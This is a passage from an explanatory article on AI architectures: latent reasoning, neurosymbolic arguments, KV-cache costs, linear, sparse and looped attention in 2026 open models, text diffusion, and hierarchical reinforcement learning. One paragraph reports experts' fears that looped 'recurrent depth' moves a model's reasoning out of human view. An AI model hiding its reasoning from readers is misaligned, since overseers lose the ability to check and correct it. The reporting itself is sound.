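These experiments show that useful reasoning doesn't have to be in language, but they don't show that hidden reasoning scales better. Words have practical advantages. GRPO trains a model by raising or lowering the probability of each token, and Coconut's vectors have no such probabilities unless a researcher adds a source of randomness. Writing a token also rounds the model's state to one of about 100,000 options, which may keep small numerical errors from building up. People can also read words, though words reflect the computation imperfectly.

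### Marcus's case for symbols

Gary Marcus thinks there is a more basic problem than the choice between words and vectors. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that the usual kinds of neural network don't reliably learn rules that apply to any value of a variable. One of his examples was a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which end in 0. When it gets an odd number, it tends to put a 0 at the end, while a person or a one-line program would copy the 1. Marcus therefore wants hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine networks that learn from examples with explicit variables, rules and records of individual things.

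The Tower of Hanoi suited this argument because classical AI programs had solved it in the 1950s. Marcus said Apple's results confirmed what he had been saying for decades. In 2026 he was still calling for new architectures.

Today's strongest systems rely on symbolic tools. They write and run programs and submit proofs to checkers. In July 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI because they did better with such tools. He has a point. The models Lawsen tested could produce the full solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi because an interpreter would carry out the 32,767 moves exactly, and no one would trust a 17-million-line proof that only a language model had checked.

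But the tools didn't require a new architecture. A transformer processes a program as text, and the same RL that trains it to solve equations can train it to write code, run it and fix what fails. The interpreters and proof checkers are conventional software, and developers didn't have to build variables or rules into the network. The evidence supports Marcus's claim that exact reasoning benefits from explicit symbols, but it counts against the stronger claim that language models can't reason exactly without a redesign.

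The remaining disagreement is about tasks that nobody has yet expressed in symbols. A checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but someone first has to turn what a client wants into that specification. AuXSpec trained a network to do part of this translation, with rewards from running the result. If that approach also works on less clearly defined tasks, the symbolic part can remain an ordinary tool. But if models continue to assign the wrong meanings to symbols, a better checker won't help, and a hybrid system would need another way to learn those meanings.

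## Is the transformer being replaced?

Developers can give a language model a calculator or a proof checker without changing its network. But they have also been changing the network itself, mainly because attention requires much more computation on long texts. Many of the new designs are hybrid models, which mix ordinary attention layers with layers that need less computation and keep a memory of fixed size. "Hybrid" here does not refer to Marcus's combination of networks and rules.

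### What attention costs

Each attention head compares every token with itself and all the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens, that makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons per head, and one of 1,048,576 tokens, the longest that many current models accept, requires about 550 billion.

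The other cost is memory. Each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. Engineers call this store the KV cache. In each layer, one token adds this many bytes:

heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. With 8 heads of 128 numbers at two bytes each, the total is 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB. MiniMax M2.5, which the Chinese company MiniMax released in February 2026, has 62 such layers, so every token takes up 248 KiB. Sebastian Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models, gives 33 KiB for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from MiniMax's competitor Moonshot. Since 1,048,576 is 1,024 × 1,024, kibibytes per token convert directly into gibibytes of cache:

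33 KiB × 1,048,576 = 33 GiB

248 KiB × 1,048,576 = 248 GiB

The second figure is hypothetical, because M2.5 accepts at most 196,608 tokens, at which point its cache reaches 46.5 GiB. But a developer who wants million-token contexts has reason to look for another design. A 248 GiB cache would fill more than three of Nvidia's H100 chips, not counting the memory needed for the model itself, and each user with a text that long would need a separate cache.

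### A memory that stays the same size

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a single matrix that the network updates at every token. The work then grows in proportion to the length of the text. Researchers proposed versions of this around 2020, but they made models less accurate, and developers of leading models left them alone for years. The versions that caught on in 2025 mostly use the delta rule:

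S_t = S_(t−1)(I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ

S is the memory, k and v are the current token's key and value, and β sets how strongly the token writes to the memory. The part in brackets is the DeltaNet matrix from the cup puzzle. The first term erases what the memory holds under the key k, and the second writes v in its place. The network reads the memory by multiplying S by a query. If β is 1 and k has length 1, a query identical to k returns exactly v.

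Suppose a text lists people's locker numbers, and the keys have only two numbers each:

| Sentence | Key | Memory afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has locker 12 | (1, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Ben has locker 30 | (0, 1) | (12, 30) |
| Ana moves to locker 15 | (1, 0) | (15, 30) |
| Cleo has locker 40 | (0.6, 0.8) | (19.2, 35.6) |

The third line shows the advantage of the delta rule, because a memory that only added new entries would now return 27 for Ana. In the fourth line, a query for Cleo correctly returns 0.6 × 19.2 + 0.8 × 35.6 = 40, but storing her locker has changed Ana's to 19.2 and Ben's to 35.6. Keys of two numbers allow only two entries that don't interfere with each other, and Cleo's was the third. Keys of 128 numbers allow 128. Full attention doesn't have this problem, because each token keeps its own entry in the cache.

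The saving is large all the same. A head with 128-number keys and values needs a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, which is as much as an ordinary cache head stores after 64 tokens. After that the cache keeps growing and the matrix doesn't. Gated DeltaNet, a popular version, adds a factor that makes old entries fade, so the network can clear out what it no longer needs. (Some newer designs go further and update part of the network's own weights as they read.)

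State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a fixed-size memory but update it by a different rule. IBM built its Granite 4.0 models mostly from Mamba-2 layers with an occasional attention layer, and claims memory savings of up to 70%. Every 2026 hybrid in Raschka's gallery keeps at least a few attention layers. Raschka (2026) explains in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that one such model keeps them because DeltaNet finds a particular earlier item less precisely than full attention does.

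### What the leading open models use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so the evidence comes from companies that release their models' weights or at least describe their architecture. The table lists the layers that connect each token to earlier ones.

| Model | 2026 | Layers | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | February | 62 full attention | 248 KiB |
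| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | February | 45 linear, 15 full | 30 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 48 state-space, 12 full | 12 KiB |
| MiniMax M3 | June | 57 sparse, 3 full | 120 KiB |
| Kimi K3 | July | 69 linear, 24 full | 27 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 69 linear, 24 sparse | 33 KiB |
| GLM-5.4 | November | 78 sparse, of which 28 run twice | About 93 KiB |

Sparse attention keeps an entry for every token but uses only some of them at each step. In DeepSeek's version, which Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.4 both use, a small network called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens and picks up to 2,048 for the attention heads to work on. At the end of a million-token text, that is one token in 512. The indexer's work still grows with the square of the text's length, but scoring a token takes much less compute than attending to it. Unlike a DeltaNet memory, the cache still contains the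 exact entry for Ana's locker, though the indexer may fail to pick it.

Sparse attention does not save memory by itself. When Moonshot converted the 24 full-attention layers of Kimi K3 to sparse ones, the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The extra 6 KiB is what the indexer would need to store one additional 128-number key in each of those layers. Kimi's cache is small mostly because the other 69 of its 93 layers have no cache that grows with the number of tokens. If all 93 layers stored as much as those 24, a million tokens would need about 128 GiB. Similarly, MiniMax M3 has a smaller cache than M2.5 because each layer stores half as much per token.

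MiniMax first tried a form of linear attention called lightning attention, in its M1 model of June 2025, but that autumn its M2 returned to full attention in every layer. Raschka writes in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that the company had found that linear attention seemed to work on ordinary prompts but was inaccurate on reasoning and in conversations with many turns. Those tasks require a model to retrieve exact details from much earlier. M2.5 kept full attention. M3 switched 57 of its 60 layers to sparse attention, and M3's successor switched the other three in October 2026.

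Moonshot came to the opposite conclusion in the same month that M2 appeared. Its experimental Kimi Linear, with 48 billion parameters, used three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer and compared well with full attention on reasoning and long texts. Moonshot reported a 75% smaller cache, which follows from the 3:1 ratio, and text generation up to six times as fast. Raschka's article left open whether the design would still work in a flagship-sized model. Kimi K3 uses almost the same ratio with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as Kimi Linear.

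The two companies' results may not conflict, because lightning attention is a simpler method than the delta rule. Ant Group's switch from one to the other is some evidence that the difference matters. Its Ling 2.5, from February 2026, used lightning attention in 70 of its 80 layers, but the model it built in October by extending Ling 3.0 Flash uses Moonshot's delta-rule layers for 63 of its 72. But companies rarely publish the comparisons behind such decisions, and Ant may have had other reasons for switching.

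### Running the same layers twice

Looped models save something else. Running layers again adds computation without adding parameters. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 78 layers. The first 26 run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once:

26 + 2 × 28 + 24 = 106 layer applications

On the second pass, the middle layers reuse the tokens that the indexer picked on the first pass and also attend to the latest 128 tokens, so the model doesn't need a second full-length cache.

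A repeated layer costs as much computing power as a new one, so the loop has to be worth it. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this with 116 small training runs. They took Hoffmann's scaling formula and replaced the number of parameters N with

N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_once counts the parameters that run once, N_rec counts those in the loop, and r is the number of passes. Another pass would be as good as a set of new layers if φ were 1, and useless if φ were 0. They found that φ was 0.46. Four passes make the looped layers count for about 1.9 times their size but use four times the compute. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. The gap remained when they trained a pair of models with about 20 times the largest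 compute budget in the main experiment. One change to how information flows between passes raised φ to 0.65, so its value depends on the model's design.

Those results measure how well a model predicts text, and loops do better on reasoning. *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory*, an article in The Decoder, describes a German team that trained 12-layer models with about 200 million parameters and let each layer run up to three times. The looped model beat an ordinary 36-layer model that used the same amount of computation by 6.4% on mathematics, but the loops barely helped on everyday knowledge. That makes sense if a model needs parameters to store facts but successive steps to work something out. Benhao Huang's *Part I* describes a similar result at a larger scale. A looped model with 8 billion stored parameters came close to or beat an ordinary 112-layer model on two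 mathematics tests and one test of reading with arithmetic, using the same amount of computation to train and run.

Z.ai claims a much larger gain for GLM-5.4, saying that its 750 billion parameters perform like 2 to 3 trillion. The Russian technology site iXBT noted in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) that the company had published neither independent tests nor full benchmark tables. The loop alone can hardly explain such a gain. Even if the second pass were worth as much as 28 new layers, the model would match one with 106/78 times as many parameters, or about 1 trillion. With a φ of 0.46 the figure is about 850 billion, although that exponent comes from small models of a different type. If Z.ai is right, most of the improvement must come from other changes in training, or from tests that depend more on reasoning than on knowing facts.

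Z.ai said that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones with the same computing power, which agrees with Schwethelm's result. So it trained the finished GLM-5 to use the second pass. In a trial with a 30-billion-parameter model, this method gave a clear improvement with about 10% more training. The biggest gains were in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long texts. Z.ai admits that the model sometimes spends too long reasoning and checking itself.

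Several smaller models use loops as well. Nanbeige 4.2 runs all 22 of its layers twice. Raschka reports that its developers found two passes to be the best compromise, because more passes gave hardly any benefit and made training much slower. A fixed second pass makes the network deeper, but the depth is still fixed, so the theoretical limit on fixed-depth networks still applies.

In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, described fears that more of the model's reasoning would take place where people can't read it. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the design as a rumor. In an earlier note he called looping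 a "tiny architectural tweak" and pointed out that a bigger ordinary model also does more computation that people can't read. That is correct for two or three passes, but it would be less reassuring for a model that could run hundreds of passes before writing a word.

### Two tiny models and a misleading name

Some people saw the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which appeared in mid-2025 with about 27 million parameters, as a more radical alternative. It solves puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI by repeatedly revising a complete answer. It has two four-layer transformer modules, one of which updates less often than the other, and its developers compared this arrangement to slow and fast processes in the brain. HRM is unrelated to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses among skills.

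HRM scored remarkably well on ARC for its size, and many readers credited its hierarchy. ARC Prize tested that explanation in August 2025 by replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop, in which the model tries to improve its last answer, mattered much more than the hierarchy.

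The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), published that October, supports the same conclusion. It drops HRM's second module and uses one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. At each step, the network updates its working notes from the puzzle and its current answer, then updates the answer from the notes. It does this up to 16 times. TRM did better than HRM on ARC, and the training cost less than $500. On Sudoku, it solved 87.4% of puzzles with two layers and 79.5% with four. It also did better without attention, though this works only because the Sudoku grid is small and always the same size.

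These models need separate training for each kind of puzzle, and they don't read text. Raschka compares them to pocket calculators and language models to general-purpose computers. The component that sounded most like a new idea contributed least to their results. They are good evidence that repeated revision can replace a great deal of size on a narrow task, but weak evidence for a new general architecture.

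### Writing all the words at once

Text diffusion changes the order in which a model writes. In training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them. To write an answer, the model starts with only hidden tokens and fills in many at a time over a series of rounds. An answer of 2,000 tokens might take 64 rounds instead of 2,000 steps, though each round processes the whole answer.

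The drawback is that tokens chosen in the same round can clash. A model asked to pick one of New York, New Orleans, Mexico City and Panama City may produce "New City" if it chooses both words at once, since each word is likely on its own. Using more rounds makes such errors rarer but saves less time. Raschka cites a study, ParallelBench, in which writing in parallel sometimes made the output dramatically worse. In May 2025, Google claimed that its experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote much faster than the company's fastest ordinary model. Gemini Diffusion scored about the same on benchmarks as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models.

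Most text diffusion models are still transformers. LLaDA, one of the best known, keeps most of the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 but changes the training objective and lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

The startup Subquadratic promises to eliminate the quadratic growth in attention's computation. On December 2, 2026, it released Savant, which uses sparse attention and accepts 4 million tokens. Full attention would need 16 times as many comparisons for 4 million tokens as for one million. The company had announced a 12-million-token model in May. Its chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, that it was starting with a smaller size so that customers could get used to it. These are the company's own claims. It is also harder for a model to use 4 million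 tokens well than to accept them. Whedon said that customers with access to million-token models usually stop at 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and that the models become less accurate as the window fills up.

### Cheaper or more capable?

Linear and sparse attention mainly reduce the computation a model needs. Both give up part of what full attention can do, and their developers generally consider it a success to match its results. IBM reports that a Granite hybrid with 3 billion parameters outperformed an earlier IBM transformer with 8 billion, but the models are from different generations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the architecture contributed. DeltaNet's advantage at tracking swaps is in principle a new ability, but a model gains it only if it learns during training to use its DeltaNet layers for this.

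There is better evidence that loops improve reasoning, at least for a given number of parameters, but the controlled comparisons show only moderate gains on mathematics and almost none on knowledge. Nothing in this group has improved reasoning as much as RL on long chains of thought.

Lower costs can still lead to new abilities indirectly. An agent that works for days produces far more text than a person would type, and a developer who pays less for each long attempt can afford more attempts in training. A company with enough chips could do the same with full attention, though, so whether the older method could have achieved as much at an affordable price depends on how long a context the job needs. The M2.5 design works well enough at 10,000 tokens, where it needs about 2.4 GiB of cache, but at a million tokens it needs seven and a half times as much cache as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

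Whether a hybrid still counts as a transformer is partly a matter of taste. Raschka considers Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next transformers with state-space parts, and Granite 4.0 a state-space model with transformer parts, but concedes that they could all belong to one category. IBM's Kate Soule called Granite "only partially transformer-based". If a transformer must have attention in most of its layers, Kimi K3.1 Pro no longer qualifies, because only 24 of its 93 layers have it.

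These companies' methods suggest a closer relationship. Moonshot switched a finished model from full to sparse attention, and Z.ai added a loop to one, both without retraining from scratch. This was possible because the rest of the network stayed the same, including the feed-forward layers that hold most of its parameters. In several leading open models, most layers no longer use the 2017 form of attention, so anyone who predicted that change was right about those models. But their developers still train them first to predict the next token, so the change does little to answer critics such as LeCun, who object more to that training goal than to attention.

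## How does hierarchical reinforcement learning work, and why has it not taken over?

An agent built on a network with linear attention or loops still makes one small decision at a time. A language model picks the next token, and a robot picks its next motor settings. In hierarchical reinforcement learning (hierarchical RL), a higher level chooses a skill or subgoal that lasts many steps, and a lower level carries it out. Researchers call an agent without these levels flat.

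Hierarchical reinforcement learning (RL) dates from the early 1990s and fits how people describe their own plans. Someone planning a vacation thinks about steps like booking a flight, not individual muscle movements. Yet flat RL, which has no such hierarchy, produced many of the field's best-known results, including the reasoning models. Good skills have proved hard to discover, and flat agents have succeeded without them on tasks that seemed to require them.

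### Thirty moves or five choices

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel through an office building. The trip takes 30 moves, each of them north, south, east or west, so the number of possible sequences is

4³⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

If the robot already has six skills, such as "go to the nearest door", and the trip takes five of them in a row, the number is

6⁵ = 7,776

A simulator running one sequence per second would take about 37 billion years to get through the first list and a little over two hours for the second.

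This comparison overstates the advantage of hierarchy, though. A learning agent doesn't try every sequence, because what it learns about one square applies to every route through that square. In a building of 100 squares, a flat agent has only 400 combinations of square and move to learn about. The huge number applies to blind search, which matters most before the robot first finds the reward. The count of 7,776 sequences also leaves out the work of learning the six skills and every route those skills can't produce.

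### Options

The standard formal version of a skill is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical RL, define an option by three parts:

| Part | What it specifies | For "go to the nearest door" |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation set | The states in which the option may start | Any square inside a room |
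| Policy | Which action to take while the option runs | Step toward the door |
| Termination function | The probability of stopping in each state | 1 at the door, 0 elsewhere |

A high-level policy chooses among the options. It can also choose single actions, which are just options that always stop after one step.

Ordinary RL describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which each decision lasts one step and what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Options last for varying numbers of steps, so the high-level task is a semi-Markov decision process. The usual learning algorithms still work if they account for the time that passes. Let Q(s, o) be the estimated value of starting option o in state s. If the option runs for k steps, earns the rewards r₁ to r_k and ends in state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate toward

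target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k × max Q(s′, o′)

The last term is the value of the best option available at the end, discounted for the k steps it took to get there. Suppose each step uses 1 unit of the robot's battery and γ is 0.9. The walk to the door takes three steps, and the best option from the door is worth 20. The target is then −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20, or 11.87. A detour of ten steps would multiply the 20 by only 0.35, so the formula penalizes slow skills.

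One run can also provide several training examples. If the stopping rule depends only on the current state, the robot could have started the same option from the second or third square, so the algorithm can update its estimates for those squares too.

### Managers and workers

Feudal methods, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1993, replace the menu of skills with subgoals. A manager network sets a subgoal, and a worker network earns a reward for reaching it, even if the subgoal was a bad idea. Only the manager is trained on the reward from the actual task. In HIRO, a method from 2018, the subgoal is a requested change of position, g, and the worker's reward at each step is

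−‖s + g − s′‖

where s is the position before the step and s′ the position after it. If the robot stands at (0, 0), g is (3, 4) and the step takes it to (3, 0), its reward is −4, because it still has a distance of 4 to go.

An agent with six options has six skills, while a worker that accepts any pair of coordinates as a subgoal has a continuous range of them. Learning to reach (3, 4) also helps it reach (3, 5). But coordinates that work well for walking are a poor way to describe folding a shirt, so the designer or the learning algorithm has to find a suitable way to represent subgoals. FeUdal Networks, a 2017 system, learned its own representation. Klissarov and colleagues report that it did significantly better than a non-hierarchical baseline on a set of Atari games and on 3D navigation.

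### What hierarchy offers and what it costs

The simplest gain is in exploration. An agent that commits to a goal such as "go to the door" sees more of a building than one that changes direction at random. On an open plain, an agent that picks a new random direction at every step is typically √100, or 10, step lengths from its start after 100 steps. If it keeps each direction for 10 steps, the distance is 10 × √10, or about 32.

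Hierarchy can also help with credit assignment, working out which decisions led to a reward. With the simplest one-step method, the first successful trip of 30 moves changes only the estimated value of the last move. The second changes the last two, and it takes about 30 successes before the first move gets any credit. If the trip consists of five options instead, the first option gets credit after about five successes.

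Skills can transfer from one task to another. For example, a robot that can open doors can use that skill in a new building. Skills also make it easier to plan with a model of the world. To look 30 moves ahead, a planner with a one-step model has to make 30 predictions, each based on the last, and the errors build up. If each option lasts six moves, a model that predicts where an option will end needs only five predictions, though Klissarov and colleagues note that errors still accumulate.

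Every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that chooses single actions, so hierarchy can't raise the best achievable result. It can only help an agent get near that result with less experience or computing power, and a poor set of skills can put it out of reach. In the survey's example, a ready-made skill for opening doors fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The designer can let the high-level policy choose single actions as well, but then the robot has ten choices at each decision instead of six, which loses some of the saving. A badly matched set of skills can even make learning slower than having none.

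### When to abandon a skill

Having to finish a skill once it has started can also waste time. Suppose the robot sets off for the north door, slips, and ends up next to the south door, which would now be quicker. If it has to finish the skill it started, it will walk back to the north door anyway.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split this cost into two parts. The agent may lose reward because it can't switch skills while it is working. It may lose more because its training taught it to make choices that suit an agent that can't switch. In a small grid world where every step costs 1, they calculated the exact expected scores:

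| | Finishes each skill in use | May switch at every step in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to finish each skill | −12 | −11 |
| Trained to switch at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first agent switch saves one step, and retraining it for switching saves three more. The agent trained to switch does worst if it has to finish every skill, because it relies on being able to switch partway through. Liu and Jing also prove that in a two-level hierarchy, if the high-level policy is optimal for its original way of working, letting it choose again at every step never lowers the expected score. With more levels this guarantee can fail, because lower levels may be optimizing different rewards.

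It would seem to follow that agents should never commit. But when Liu and Jing let agents switch at every step from the start of training, they learned less well. The best results generally came from an agent that finished its skills while collecting experience but learned as if it could switch at any time. They tested it on Four Rooms, a standard grid of rooms joined by doorways, with eight options and random disturbances that affected a third of moves. The figures are the average number of steps to the goal:

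| Disturbance | Committed agent | Same agent, allowed to switch | Trained for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips to a neighboring square | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jumps to a random square | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The gains varied on simulated robots. Letting a trained agent switch options freely raised its success rate from 49% to 72% on one randomized reaching task, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points on three others. On a running task with two options, a second stage of training with free switching changed the average score from 2,257 to 2,269, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The experiments are small, but they suggest that committing to an option is more useful when an agent is gathering experience than when it is using what it has learned.

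### Why skills are hard to discover

A programmer can write the skills by hand, but then the agent is limited to what the programmer thought of. Most research has therefore tried to make agents discover skills for themselves, but researchers don't agree on what makes a skill good. Some methods look for bottlenecks, such as doorways that many successful routes pass through. Others train a second network to guess from the robot's movements which skill it is using, and reward skills that are easy to tell apart. That can produce varied behavior without any task, but the skills often cover only a small area and may not be useful.

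Option-critic, from 2017, avoids the need for a separate definition. It adjusts the options' policies and stopping rules by gradient descent to increase the reward from the task itself. The stopping rule depends on an advantage, which compares the value of continuing the current option with the average value of the options the high-level policy would choose instead:

advantage = value of continuing − value of choosing again

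If the advantage of continuing an option is negative, the algorithm makes stopping more likely. A good high-level policy nearly always picks the best option available, so continuing can at most tie with choosing again. The updates therefore push almost entirely toward stopping, until every option lasts one step and the agent no longer has a working hierarchy. The hierarchy can also collapse when one option takes over and runs for the whole task. Both outcomes are consistent with the algorithm's objective, since single actions are enough to earn the maximum reward.

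The usual remedy is to add a small bonus, c, to the advantage, so that the agent keeps its current option unless switching would gain more than c. If continuing is worth 9.8 and choosing again is worth 10, the advantage is −0.2 and the option becomes more likely to stop. With c = 0.5, the total is +0.3 and the option becomes more likely to continue. But someone has to choose c for each task, and Klissarov and colleagues still list the collapse as an open problem. When the method works, the options can be reusable. In Four Rooms, agents with learned options adapted better than agents without options after the experimenters moved the goal.

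When several levels train at once, each also has to learn while the others are changing. Suppose the manager sets the door as a subgoal early in training, and the poorly trained worker ends up in a corner. The stored record of that attempt makes the door look like a bad subgoal, although the worker may since have learned to reach it. HIRO deals with this by replacing the subgoal in old records with whichever one would make the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions.

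The same problem affects the states in which an option may start. If an option fails from some square, the agent learns not to start it there. Without more practice from that square, the option never improves there, and the set of permitted starts shrinks.

Even when discovery works, finding the hierarchy can take more experience and computing power than solving the task with a flat agent, which Klissarov and colleagues call a common pitfall. As an invented example, suppose discovery takes 10 million steps, a flat agent needs 2 million steps per task and an agent with the skills needs half a million. The hierarchical agent will have used more steps in total until it completes its seventh task. Hierarchy therefore looks worse in a test with one task than it might over a robot's working life. Offline data or a pretrained model can reduce the training needed for discovery by supplying some of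 the skills in advance.

### Is it the hierarchy or the exploration?

By 2019 hierarchical agents were solving simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues investigated why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). Nachum had helped develop HIRO, a hierarchical method, so he had little reason to be biased against the approach.

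The team used a four-legged robot in four tasks: walking through a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle out of its way to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and pushing a block through a maze. In their version of HIRO, the manager set a new subgoal every 10 steps. They considered that hierarchy might help by making learning easier, because the manager makes fewer and more meaningful decisions, or by improving exploration.

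To separate these, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. In each round of training, 30% of the shadow's examples came from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. If large, meaningful actions made learning easier, the shadow should have fallen behind even with good experience. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. To do this, it needed to use the actual rewards from three consecutive steps in each update, as in the option formula with k = 3. This multi-step method is easy to add to a flat agent, but it had not been enough on its own to solve the tasks.

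The team then tried to copy only the hierarchical agent's style of exploration, without a manager deciding what to do next. One method alternated between two flat agents, each keeping control for a stretch of steps. The first tried to reach random positions, and the second tried to earn the task's reward. Another method used five flat agents that all pursued the task's reward, and picked one at random for each stretch. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks, and at least one method matched it on each task. Longer stretches usually worked better than switching at every step.

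This is good evidence that most of hierarchy's advantage on these tasks came from exploring persistently. Nicholas Jong and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2008 using simpler grid worlds. They found that exploration was a key benefit, but only with specially designed options, and that most of the remaining benefit came from storing past experience and training on it again, which is called experience replay. Most flat agents now do this too. Liu and Jing's 2026 results also fit, since their agents benefited from commitment mainly while collecting experience.

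The 2019 result is too narrow to show that hierarchy is unnecessary. The goal-reaching agent received its goals as coordinates, so the researchers had already told it what kind of change was worth seeking. The successful flat methods also used a separate network for each agent, and did worse when the team merged the networks. All four tasks involved the same robot, and each agent learned a single task, so the study couldn't measure transfer between tasks, the benefit that would best justify the effort of discovering skills.

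### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 looked like a game that would need hierarchy, because many choices pay off only much later. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base in matches of about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 moves per game. When OpenAI (2018) announced that the system had beaten amateur teams, the company wrote that RL researchers, including its own, had generally believed such long horizons would need something fundamentally new, such as hierarchical RL.

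OpenAI Five used flat RL instead. Each of the five characters had its own copy of a network built around an LSTM, and an existing algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization trained it through games against itself. One important setting was the discount factor γ. During training OpenAI raised it from 0.998 to 0.9997. The time it takes for a future reward to lose half its weight is

ln 0.5 / ln γ

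steps, which comes to 346 steps, or 46 seconds, for the lower value and about 2,300 steps, or five minutes, for the higher one.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, often because they were losing.

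The result refuted the belief that a flat agent could not learn to play well over tens of thousands of moves, but OpenAI Five had a good deal of help. Its reward included points for gold, kills and similar signs of progress, so it got feedback throughout a 45-minute game instead of only at the end. Handwritten rules determined which items to buy and in what order to improve the characters' abilities. Matches used only 17 of the game's 117 characters. In the 2018 version, OpenAI assigned each character to certain parts of the map at the start of a training game and penalized it for leaving them too early. This is another way to make an agent explore persistently, without using a hierarchy.

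The other substitute for hierarchy was experience, which OpenAI put at about 45,000 years of play in total. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three years. The match against OG didn't test the main promise of hierarchy, which is learning from less experience. It shows that a company may not need hierarchy if it can afford to simulate enough play, but someone training a physical robot or an agent that deals with customers can't get 45,000 years of practice.

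### Did a hierarchy form by itself?

A network might also develop something like subgoals without its designers adding them. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for them in the LSTM's memory. They trained small networks to read that memory and predict events such as which building a character would attack next. The predictions were often right 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy came to defend it.

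This is certainly evidence that the agent's memory held information about the future. Raiman and colleagues also read it as evidence that the agent planned toward subgoals, but an agent can predict an event without planning it. The same method could predict which of the agent's own buildings the enemy would destroy, and those attacks were not the agent's plans. A stronger test would be to change the supposed subgoal inside the memory and see whether the characters went somewhere else.

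If subgoals do form inside a large enough network, intelligence might require hierarchy without researchers having to build it. Klissarov and colleagues define hierarchical RL by how an agent learns behavior rather than by the shape of its network, and they accept that a single network could hold options in its weights. Language-model agents are even harder to classify, since they can write a list of subgoals in plain text.

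### Sutton's OaK

Sutton makes the most ambitious current case for building hierarchy into the learning process. His OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture is part of the broader research program in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022). He presented OaK in a talk that the Alberta research institute Amii published as *The OaK Architecture* (2025), and again at MIT in May 2026.

Sutton argues that the world is too large for an agent to store a complete model of it, if only because it contains other agents whose minds are as complex as the agent's own. The agent has to rely on simplifications, and since designers can't foresee which ones it will need, it must keep creating them as it goes along. At MIT he illustrated this with a video of a baby who went from toy to toy and, without anyone setting the task, tried to make one of them sound again.

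The abstract on NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* page gives five steps by which an agent could do the same. For an artificial agent with a rattle, they might look like this:

1. **Construct a feature.** The agent combines simpler signals into a new one that is high when the rattle sounds.
2. **Pose a subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making that signal high.
3. **Learn an option.** By trial and error, it learns a policy for grasping and shaking the rattle, and a rule for when to stop.
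4. **Learn a model of the option.** It learns to predict what shaking the rattle leads to, including how much reward it earns on the way.
5. **Plan with the model.** It can now consider shaking the rattle as a single step in a longer plan, for example to attract a parent's attention.

The agent can build new features from the results and repeat the process at a higher level, limited only by its computing power. All its parts keep learning throughout. Each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts with experience so that it can preserve settled knowledge while quickly changing something else.

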